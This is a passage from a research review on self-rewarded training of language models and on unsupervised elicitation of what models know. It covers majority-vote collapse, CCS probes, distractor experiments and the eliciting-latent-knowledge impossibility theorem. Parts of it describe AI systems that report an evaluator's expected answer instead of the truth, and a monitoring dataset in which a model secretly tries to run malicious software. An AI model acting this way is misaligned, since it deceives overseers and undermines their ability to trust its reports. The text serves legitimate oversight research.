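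Researchers haven't settled how much each explanation accounts for. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that its own training data was contaminated and finds that random rewards mainly change the entropy of the model's output. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, adds that strong models may gain from almost any training, but considers the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

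The explanations cover different parts of the evidence. Learning to stop and to state the answer properly could explain most of the single-attempt gains, including the pattern across difficulty levels. It could also raise majority accuracy if many rollouts had been left out of the vote because they had no readable answer. Contamination could explain why wrong majorities on MATH-500 became right, since training might make a stored answer easier to recall, which would also be reporting what the model already knew. It is a weaker explanation for AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised less. Wilson's 13 repaired problems come from a newer model that Wu did not audit, but memorisation can't be ruled out there either, because MATH-500 is older than that model.

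None of this easily explains the gap between votes and gold labels in Wilson's runs. Both runs used the same model and the same questions in the same order, so any gain from format or from training itself should have appeared in both. The seven-point difference in majority accuracy probably came from information about correctness.

### How much is settled before training starts

If most gains come from abilities the model already had, those gains should be predictable from the starting model. Two studies from 2026 tested this. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, varying the number of training problems, the share of wrong labels and the source of the reward. Before training, the researchers kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, which removed those it never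 solved.

By the time its training reward levelled off, Qwen2.5-1.5B had gained 32.1 points on MATH-500 from eight gold-labelled mathematics problems and 32.3 points from eight gold-labelled science problems. Eight science problems can't teach that much mathematics, so training must have brought out ability the model already had. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum training reward sooner but gained only 10.8 points from the mathematics problems and 7.3 from the science problems.

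The researchers had expected the weaker models to lack variety, but Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's. On mathematics, Llama lacked faithful reasoning (steps that support the final answer), as judged by another language model. Many of its correct answers did not follow from the text before them, which suggests that it was memorising answers.

They then tried to repair Llama-3.2-3B-Base before reinforcement learning by training it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, fine-tuning it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems, or doing both. Control versions learned only the final solutions to the same problems. After reinforcement learning on majority votes, only the versions fine-tuned on worked reasoning had improved substantially, and the one with both treatments improved most. Llama's off-the-shelf instruction-tuned model stayed flat or declined. They conclude that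 such reinforcement learning is "the final stage of a pipeline whose success is largely determined before RL begins".

The experiment supports them, at least for one small model in one subject. It also shows that the knowledge came from text written mostly by people and from reasoning that the researchers kept only if it ended in a correct answer. The majority vote then used material that an outside check had already filtered.

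*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) compared five label-free rewards on models of different strength. One was a pure length penalty, which gives shorter answers a higher reward regardless of their content. On Qwen3-8B, it raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly above the 62.6% reached with gold labels. A Llama model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning gained less than a point and soon collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weakest model, collapsed at once under every label-free reward.

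The benchmarks included AIME 2026, which is newer than all the models and so can't be in their training data. On that test, the length penalty raised Qwen3-8B's score from 9.2% to 36.7% with answers limited to about 4,000 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit, the untrained model scored 28.1%, so more than two-thirds of the gain was available just by giving the model room to finish its answers. All the label-free runs eventually collapsed, and the researchers stopped each one at its best validation score, which can't be found without an answer key.

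Their results also count against the claim that the starting model decides everything. One of the five rewards adds up certainty across tokens without averaging, so longer answers score higher. It made Qwen3-8B collapse from the beginning, while the length penalty matched gold labels on the same model. A strong starting model seems necessary for label-free training to help, but a bad reward can still make that model collapse.

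### Telling derivation from selection

Most of these gains could come from better selection, in which training makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Deriving new knowledge would mean producing answers it could not produce before. An experiment could distinguish the two if it ruled out simpler explanations in advance.

The questions should come from a program, as Wu's arithmetic expressions did, so that no model has seen them and the program can compute every answer. The model should already finish its answers in the required format and have ample room to write. Before training, the experimenters would sample each held-out question perhaps 10,000 times, because a vote of 64 samples can be wrong by chance even when the right answer is the model's most common one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates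 this error from cases where the most common answer is wrong, and only those cases can show that training repairs a wrong majority. If the right answer never appears in 10,000 samples, its probability is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

The experimenters would then train four copies of the model for the same number of steps, fixed beforehand so that nobody can use the answer key to choose when to stop. One copy would train on majority votes, one on gold labels, one on a length penalty and one on coin tosses. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) already uses random rewards this way, to measure how well a model can do without any feedback on correctness. This control matters because the prompt can bring out a skill even when neither the problem nor the reward contains anything useful. In the paper's experiments with training on strings of random tokens, the outcome depended sharply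 on whether a mathematics instruction came with them.

If voting only improves selection, the vote-trained copy should improve on questions where the right answer already turned up fairly often, and stay at zero where it never did. If voting lets the model derive new answers, that copy should start solving some of the questions that had no right answer in 10,000 samples, and solve more of them than the copies trained on coin tosses or length. A gain that builds on itself would be more convincing, with training on ten-step expressions making the votes on fifteen-step ones right, and training on those letting the model solve twenty-step ones.

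Whether self-reward derives an answer or draws out one the model already had depends partly on the sampling budget, because a language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability. An answer that appears once in a million attempts is present in the model, but nobody could pick it out by voting, so it seems fair to count making it common as deriving it. The copy trained on gold labels shows whether the hardest questions were learnable at all. If it also fails on them, the vote-trained copy's failure would not be evidence about self-reward.

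## What happens when most of the model's answers are wrong

On a problem at the edge of a model's ability, few of its rollouts reach the right answer. Overseers would most want self-reward to work on such problems, but a vote among the rollouts is least useful there.

### The jury theorem in both directions

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet asked when a jury does better than a single juror. Suppose $n$ voters, with $n$ odd, choose independently between two options, and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

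$$P_n=\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Condorcet's jury theorem states that $P_n$ climbs toward 1 as the jury grows if $p$ is above one half, and falls toward 0 if $p$ is below it.

| Votes | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Real jurors hear the same evidence and talk to each other, so their mistakes are correlated. Rollouts come closer to the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem assumes, because the model generates each one separately. But on hard questions, they violate the theorem's assumption that each voter is right more than half the time.

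Training on majority votes makes the failure worse because it changes the model that produces later answers. When the model's accuracy is 40%, a majority vote of 15 answers is still right about 20% of the time. If training on wrong majorities lowers the accuracy to 30%, the vote is right 5% of the time, and at 20% accuracy it is right 0.4% of the time.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for a set of questions with two possible answers, the share of wrong pseudo-labels approaches the share of questions on which the model is right less than half the time as the number of rollouts grows. Extra rollouts remove the noise around that share but cannot lower it. In the paper's test on AMC problems with a model specialised in mathematics, going from 16 to 64 rollouts made the improvement steadier. On the harder DAPO set, He and colleagues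 found that more rollouts brought collapse sooner. The theorem suggests how both results could be true, since a larger vote more reliably picks the model's most likely answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Most mathematics problems have more than two possible answers, which helps the vote because wrong rollouts can split among many answers. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, with a 2% chance of a slip at each. Only 13% of rollouts would get through without a slip. But if every slip led to a different wrong answer, no wrong answer would get more than 2%, and a vote of 64 would nearly always pick the right one. In the car question, by contrast, the same shortcut leads most of the wrong rollouts to 45. The vote can therefore succeed even when most rollouts are wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

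This is a problem for many of the questions an overseer would ask. Whether an argument is sound, or whether one plan is safer than another, has only one wrong answer, so the wrong rollouts all agree.

### How often the vote is wrong

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the most common answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. The table below shows their accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The wrong-majority column is 100% minus the accuracy of a vote among 16 attempts.

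| Benchmark | One attempt, before training | Vote of 16, before training | Wrong majorities | One attempt, after training on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35% | 73.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 51% | 48.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 81% | 15.8% |

The trained model beat the majority vote it started from by eight points on MATH-500, matched it on AMC, and fell short of it by about one problem in 30 on AIME 2024. If that pattern is real, the spillover that corrects wrong majorities weakens as wrong majorities become more common.

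The evidence for it is weak, though. When He and colleagues ran the same model on the same 30 AIME problems, a vote of 1,024 attempts did nearly twice as well as this vote of 16, and training still clearly outperformed the larger vote. Some of the 81% must therefore come from the small vote or the test setup.

Difficulty is also confounded with memorisation. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base, shown only part of each problem, answered 52% of MATH-500 correctly but only about 3% of AIME 2025. The majority answer may be wrong less often on older and easier benchmarks partly because the models have seen the questions. If so, it would be wrong more often on fresh questions of the same difficulty.

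### Training on wrong majorities

AIME 2025 is hard and new enough to show what happens when almost every label is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* trained five models on its 30 problems for 240 passes, using their own majority votes as labels, and graded each model at the end of training rather than at its best point.

| Model | One attempt, before training | One attempt, after training on votes |
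|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% | 15.2% |

In the paper's Qwen2.5-1.5B run, the pseudo-labels were almost never right at any point in training. Agreement, the share of rollouts giving the most common answer, still rose close to 1, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had little accuracy to lose, since it started at 0.8%, or about eight right answers in 960 attempts, so the clearer result is that agreement rose nearly to its maximum with almost no correct labels.

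The 3.3% for Qwen2.5-3B is exactly one problem in 30, and two other voting methods ended on the same figure. A model that always solved one problem and never solved the other 29 would get this score, so training had apparently made the model consistent on every problem and right on one of them. An overseer who could see only how consistently the model answered each problem would have found all 30 answers equally convincing.

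When the right answer starts as a sizeable minority, its loss is easier to observe. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through training on majority votes. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the majority was still changing from step to step, but only 3.3% once the majority settled. Across three models and two benchmarks, they count 21.6% of problems as degraded by training and 0.7% as newly learned.

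On MATH-500, the damage is concentrated in the weakest model. Lin and colleagues class 53.8% of problems as degraded for the Llama model, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Yet the Llama model's average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% over the same training. If more than half of the problems got worse while the average rose, most of the losses must have been small. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* found that the same Llama model, trained with a more cautious method, kept about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its first majority vote had solved. Lin and colleagues also chart the right answer's decline only on problems that ended badly, so the chart was bound to show some decline.

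Removing the wrong labels is a more direct test. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics in three ways: with gold labels, with majority votes, and with majority votes after masking every question whose vote was wrong. With unmasked votes, the models improved for a while, but the accuracy of the votes kept falling and then the models' performance collapsed. The masked runs stayed stable.

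This is the best evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse. It also bears on the dispute over Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements, in which the errors in majority votes appeared harmless during the first 20 steps. Over a longer run, the errors evidently do harm. However, masking also removes the questions that the model finds hardest and leaves those on which it already mostly agrees with itself, so the masked model gets fewer and smaller updates. Very small training sets probably stay stable for a similar reason. Masking the same number of questions at random would show how much of the stability comes from removing errors and how much from training less. Masking the wrong votes also requires an answer key, so it can't prevent collapse when there are no labels.

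### Whether errors beyond human competence would be shared

The errors that Wilson and colleagues measured were scattered, so they tended to cancel, but they came from competition-style mathematics problems that people had already solved. On problems beyond human competence, there are reasons to expect both scattered errors and systematic ones, which tend not to cancel.

Slips in long calculations should stay scattered however advanced the subject is, but misunderstanding a concept should produce consistent errors. If a model misunderstands how some class of drugs interacts, it will make the same mistake on every question that depends on the interaction, and the updates from those questions will add up. Conceptual errors seem likely to be more common on frontier questions, which are often difficult because nobody has got the relevant concept right yet.

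Known misconceptions are a partial test. On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues got much better judgments from a model than it gave at first, even allowing for the leak in their consistency rule. So a model can learn a popular error from its training text and still recognise it as an error. But the model had help, because encyclopedias and fact-checking sites have published corrections to these errors. It would have no corrections to learn from if everyone held the misconception.

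Different models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

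Some of this agreement is less alarming than it sounds, because good test writers choose tempting wrong options, and in some cases the answer key is wrong and both models are right. Two models might also choose the same tempting answer on one question without having a common misconception, so their agreement is not necessarily a shared error in this report's sense. But the trend with capability is bad for remedies that pool several models, such as the paired training of Yuan and colleagues. If the most capable models increasingly fail together, pooling will help least on the questions where an overseer has nothing else to rely on.

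### Recovering a correct minority

If the right answer is among the model's answers but outvoted, perhaps some other self-generated signal could identify it. A similar approach works with people. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would answer. Many said yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Even people who knew this expected most others to say yes, because they could see how tempting the mistake was. So "no" got more votes than people had predicted. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share, which here is "no", the correct answer.

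To see why this works, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would say yes if it were not. Nobody is sure which case is real, so everyone predicts a figure between 65% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 65% say yes. That is below almost any prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule chooses it. If Philadelphia had been the capital, 90% would have said yes, which is above almost any prediction, and the rule would have chosen "yes". In the researchers' tests, on subjects from general knowledge to skin lesions, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

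The rule depends on some voters having information that the others lack. Rollouts all come from the same weights and the same question, so a rollout's only private information is what it worked out along the way. That might sometimes be enough. A rollout that works out that the car spends twice as long on the slow leg could also predict that many other attempts will answer 45. But the lone answer of 50 would also look surprisingly popular, because rollouts don't predict random slips. With many possible answers, the rule has to separate a rare insight from a rare mistake, which the counts alone don't do. Training on the rule would add another weakness, since a model could raise its reward by learning to predict low shares for the answers it favours.

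Researchers have tried simpler methods with language models. Lin and colleagues give a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes, for as long as the majority keeps changing. In the eight rollouts on the car question, 40 has two votes and would qualify, while 50 has one and would not. Used alone, this reward raised average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks by 1.8 to 3.5 points compared with plain voting, depending on the model. It helps a strong minority answer last longer, whether or not that answer is right. It does nothing for an answer that appears in 5% of rollouts, and Lin and colleagues find little room to intervene when initial accuracy is near zero.

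*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang et al., 2026) introduces SCOPE, which splits the rollouts into subgroups and takes a separate vote in each, so that several answers can serve as targets. The paper reports a relative improvement of 13.1% on AIME 2025, which would raise a model's score from 15% to about 17%. When Lin and colleagues ran SCOPE on the same benchmark, it beat plain voting with two of the three models and did slightly worse with the third.

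Wu, Tan and colleagues go further and ignore vote counts in *Beyond Majority Voting* (ICML 2026), a different paper with the same main title. They observe that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority. Their method groups rollouts by final answer, takes one representative from each group and shortens it to its main steps. The model then compares these candidates and picks the most plausible one as the pseudo-label. On the car question, it would consider 40 on equal terms with 45, even though 40 has two votes and 45 has five. The method raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points higher than plain voting did.

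That gain is encouraging but small, about three problems out of 30. More importantly, it comes from a different kind of signal. Like the self-grading in He and colleagues' Countdown runs, comparison depends on the model judging answers better than it writes them, so it can work even when the right answer is rare. But if the model has a concept wrong, its judgments will probably be wrong as well as its answers. A model that always calculates the average of two speeds as their midpoint would write 45 and also prefer 45 when comparing answers.

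Starting accuracy matters too. Qwen3-8B began at 29.1%, so it was already producing plenty of right answers to choose from. If each rollout has a 5% chance of producing the right answer, 64 rollouts will include it at least once 96% of the time. That falls to 47% if the chance is 1%, and to 6% if it is 0.1%. On the problems furthest beyond the model's ability, the right answer will usually be missing from the candidates, so the comparison can only choose among wrong ones.

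## Whether consistency picks out the truth

When most rollouts are wrong, an overseer could look for the most mutually consistent set of answers, as Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) does, instead of taking a majority vote. But a false account of the world can also be perfectly consistent.

Take five claims about the Moon and the Great Wall of China.

| Claim | The truth | A popular belief | A Moon-landing denier |
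|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Great Wall is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | False | True | True |
| 2. The Great Wall is not visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | True | False | False |
| 3. Astronauts have walked on the Moon. | True | True | False |
| 4. No astronaut has walked on the Moon. | False | False | True |
| 5. An astronaut has stood on the Moon and been able to see the Great Wall with the naked eye. | False | True | False |

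Logic requires that exactly one of claims 1 and 2 is true, exactly one of claims 3 and 4 is true, and claim 5 is true exactly when claims 1 and 3 both are. These rules exclude 28 of the 32 possible labellings. The remaining four are the three in the table and that of a denier who knows that the wall is too narrow to see. The rules don't favour the true labelling over the other three. Each further independent fact doubles the number of consistent labellings, so 20 such facts leave more than a million.

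ICM also scores how well the model predicts each label from the others, which should rule out random mixtures of opinion. It may not rule out the popular belief or the denier's account, because a language model is trained on text by people who hold those views. Given that somebody denies the Moon landings, the model can predict many of that person's other opinions.

### A probe trained on logic alone

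Well before ICM, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use consistency in this way. Their paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people may write falsehoods even while its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads a text, still represent what is true. CCS therefore looks for the answer in the activations rather than in what the model writes.

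For each yes-no question, CCS builds two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. To remove the most obvious difference between them, the last word, CCS subtracts the average activations of all "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and does the same for the "No" statements. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the statement is true. Training uses no labels and doesn't change the language model.

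Let $p^+$ be the probe's probability for the "Yes" statement and $p^-$ its probability for the "No" statement. For each question, training minimises

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2.$$

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could satisfy this by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second part, the confidence term, penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero.

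| Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers and have the same loss, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but can't tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires gold labels. They also suggested a way to identify the false group without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the claim that both are true is also false, and the group the probe puts that claim in is the false one. This rule can't distinguish the truth from the Moon-landing denier's opinions, which also follow it.

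Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on gold labels gave 83.7%. (The averages leave out a sixth model, which had trained on most of the test sets.) When Burns and colleagues put absurdly wrong answers at the start of the prompt, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy didn't fall. Correct answers at the start had a similar effect, so the prompt may have confused the model, and the result isn't good evidence that CCS reads what a model represents rather than what it outputs.

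### Why any feature can minimise the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge.

A probe can reach the minimum loss of zero by following any rule that answers yes or no to every question, such as "yes if the question has an odd number of letters". The probe assigns the "Yes" statement probability 1 and the "No" statement probability 0 when the rule's answer is yes, and the reverse when it is no. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe assigns probability 1 to the statement that cats are not mammals.

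Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers. The construction replaces both of the original probe's probabilities $p$ with $1-p$ on every question where it disagrees with the chosen answers. This only reverses the sign of the number that the consistency term squares, so that term doesn't change. The confidence term doesn't change either, provided it treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the original loss.

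These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations may be unable to count letters. The probe that training finds depends on salience, or how much a feature stands out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether they could make the method pick up a different feature.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes were meant to learn whether the review was positive, but their accuracy on that fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, which was positive or negative at random, and the probes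 learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's. Probes trained on correct labels still worked in these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer.

Alice's opinion could also influence the probes without appearing next to the question. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who disliked capitalism and always misclassified texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies, but stayed accurate on other topics. Simpler methods, such as grouping the activations into two clusters, mostly avoided the error.

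An instruction-tuned model was less affected by Alice's opinion, and the probes tracked it only after the prompt had repeated it several times. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may have been detecting whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the one Alice had used, rather than representing her opinion.

Both papers used models that are now old, and later work tried to fix the weakness. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito and colleagues grouped similar pairs of activations and subtracted each group's average, which should remove a distraction that forms its own group. Burns later co-authored the ICM paper, which dropped the probe and scored whole sets of labels. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that methods with stricter consistency rules would avoid crude distractions like Banana but not the beliefs of other people, because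 a capable model can simulate those beliefs and they obey the same rules as the model's own.

### Three obstacles in realistic data

Canavan and colleagues tested this prediction on a wider range of methods, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each of their datasets removed one of the advantages that earlier benchmarks had given elicitation methods.

| Obstacle | Data | What the methods had to judge | Model size |
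|---|---|---|---|
| Salient feature other than truth | School mathematics (GSM8K), with a cue favouring one of two solutions | Which solution is correct | 8B |
| Salient feature other than truth | Political statements rated by fact-checkers (LIAR) | Whether a statement is accurate, or whether it is left-wing | 8B |
| Salient feature other than truth | Comments from a news site (Civil Comments) | Whether a comment is toxic, or whether it is sexually explicit | 8B |
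| Imbalanced training set | GSM8K, with between 0% and 100% correct solutions | Whether a solution is correct | 8B |
| Imbalanced training set | Sequences of ten computer commands (Ctrl-Z), with 50%, 99% or 100% safe ones | Whether a sequence is malicious | 8B and 70B |
| Unanswerable questions | GSM8K mixed with political opinions | Whether a solution is correct, without false confidence about opinions | 70B |

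Some of the methods used prompting, including the bootstrapping that Shrivastava and colleagues tested, and others were probes. One probe used CCS, and another used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the pairs of activations differ most. An "easy-to-hard" probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would also recognise truth elsewhere. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model.

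On the mathematics problems, the most damaging cue was a sentence in the prompt saying that a professor favoured one of the answers. It lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points, although the professor was right only half the time. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Unlike most distractions, a professor's opinion is good evidence in ordinary text, so a method that relies on it is using a normally reliable sign of the truth that was unreliable here.

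The political statements are more worrying because the distraction was already in the data. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method tracked political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was accurate, every method except some ensembles of PCA probes still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. On the news comments, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness or more closely. Part of the failure on political statements may be that a small model answering without written reasoning lacks the knowledge to judge whether a claim about a budget was accurate. Even so, an overseer who asked about accuracy would get labels for political leaning.

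CCS and PCA did at least as well on training sets with only wrong solutions as on balanced ones, but much worse when all the solutions were correct. Canavan and colleagues call the good result on wrong solutions surprising and don't explain it. Imbalance ought to hurt CCS, because if every solution in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" statement is false and every "No" statement is true. Subtracting each group's average should then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words.

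The command sequences came from GPT-4o mini, which was either doing a task honestly or secretly trying to download and run malicious software. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen malicious sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one, where CCS had scored 0.75 with a balanced set. The easy-to-hard probe isn't trained on the imbalanced set, so the imbalance can't affect it.

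For the unanswerable questions, a good method would give extreme scores to mathematics solutions and middling scores to opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. This share would be close to 100% if a method gave every opinion the same middling score, and exactly 50% if it scored opinions and solutions alike. No method without gold labels for the task reached 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. In their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct, so its labels were consistent but described a political position.

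Even these results overstate how well the probes would work without labels. Like Burns and colleagues, Canavan and colleagues used gold labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". They also took the activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems.

### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

If the most salient feature in the data is the wrong one, a less salient one may be right, so Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes in two ways. One gave each probe an equal vote and reversed any probe that mostly disagreed with the ones already included. The other gave more weight to probes that did well on the labelled statements about numbers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on this easy task counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

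For the other remedy, they trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on gold labels for the easy ones. The hard questions would supply candidate features, and the easy labels would rule out those unrelated to truth.

Both remedies helped sometimes, but no method worked reliably on all three obstacles. Only ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political trap in the fact-checking data, and they did not avoid the similar trap in the news comments. When the professor's opinion was in the prompt, rescaling the probes so that no single one dominated reduced accuracy, and Cluster-norm brought no appreciable improvement.

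The easy-labels approach depends on what the easy and hard tasks have in common. Comparing two numbers involves truth but little politics, so training a probe on this task doesn't teach it to track political leaning. But the training also doesn't teach it to separate truth from what people generally believe, since nobody disagrees about which number is larger.

### The impossibility of certain honesty

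Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in 2021 and named it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. The task is to find a training strategy that makes an AI system report what it knows, however training has shaped its internal workings. For example, a model that a reviewer trains to say whether programs are correct might learn to report whether they are correct, or it might learn to predict the reviewer's verdict. Christiano and colleagues call the second kind of model a human simulator.

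In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that some training strategies can't exclude the simulator. They describe the world as a diagram of variables linked by cause and effect. One variable, $Y$, is the fact in question. The AI system sees some of the other variables and gives an answer $D$. An evaluator, who may see different ones, makes a best guess $E$ about $Y$, and the system gets a reward of 1 if $D$ matches $E$. An honest system always answers with the value of $Y$ it considers most probable.

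The proof compares two goals that a system might acquire in training:

$$U_{\text{truth}}=1\ \text{if } D \text{ is the most probable value of } Y,\qquad U_{\text{eval}}=1\ \text{if } D=E,$$

with a value of 0 otherwise. Suppose the evaluator is right about every question in training. The same answers then maximise both goals, so a system pursuing $U_{\text{eval}}$ behaves exactly like an honest one and earns the same reward. Suppose also that the evaluator would be wrong about some question outside training. There the two goals call for different answers, and the system pursuing $U_{\text{eval}}$ gives the evaluator's. Since the reward never distinguished the two systems, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce either. Perfect feedback during training therefore can't guarantee honesty.

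A stronger theorem applies if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. The answers that earn the most reward then include those mistakes, so every system that gets the best possible reward is a simulator. Unpredictable mistakes needn't have this effect, because the system's best guess about the evaluator's judgment is still its best guess about the truth.

The theorems assume that the AI system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so the system can't have concepts that people lack. They also assume that the system is never mistaken about what it observes and that every question asks for the value of one variable. The stronger theorem also requires that the system's answer affects nothing except its reward, and it holds for almost all such environments. Most of these assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice,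 so relaxing them seems unlikely to help the developers.

The theorem's important assumption is that the training strategy is indifferent between two systems, which Friedl and colleagues define as meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. The result is therefore close to a restatement of its premise, and it gives no probability for the bad outcome. Real training procedures favour some solutions over others. If reporting the truth is simpler than modelling an evaluator's mistakes, training might produce an honest system nearly every time. But pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, so simulating a person could be the easier solution. Nobody knows which tendency is stronger in very capable models, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that an honest system is either likely or unlikely.

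The theorem covers any evaluator that would be wrong somewhere outside training, including human raters and experts as well as self-reward. For questions about proofs, it does not apply to a proof checker that never errs, because the checker's verdict always matches the truth. Majority votes are in a worse position than careful human raters because they are often wrong during training. If their errors are predictable, as shared errors are, something like the stronger theorem should apply. The match is only approximate, because the theorem treats the evaluator as fixed, whereas a majority vote taken during training changes as the model does.

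The theorem applies only to strategies that depend on behaviour alone. Rewarding a system partly for what its activations represent could break the tie between an honest system and a simulator, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this. But the developers would first need to know which activations represent the system's own beliefs, and CCS failed to identify them.

### Whether truth stands out

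People who favour elicitation can accept all these proofs and still expect the method to work. They can reply that many accounts are logically consistent, but the true one is usually the easiest to find. A representation of what is true can help a model predict text about medicine, cricket and tax law, while a representation of a Moon-landing denier's opinions helps with much less of that text.

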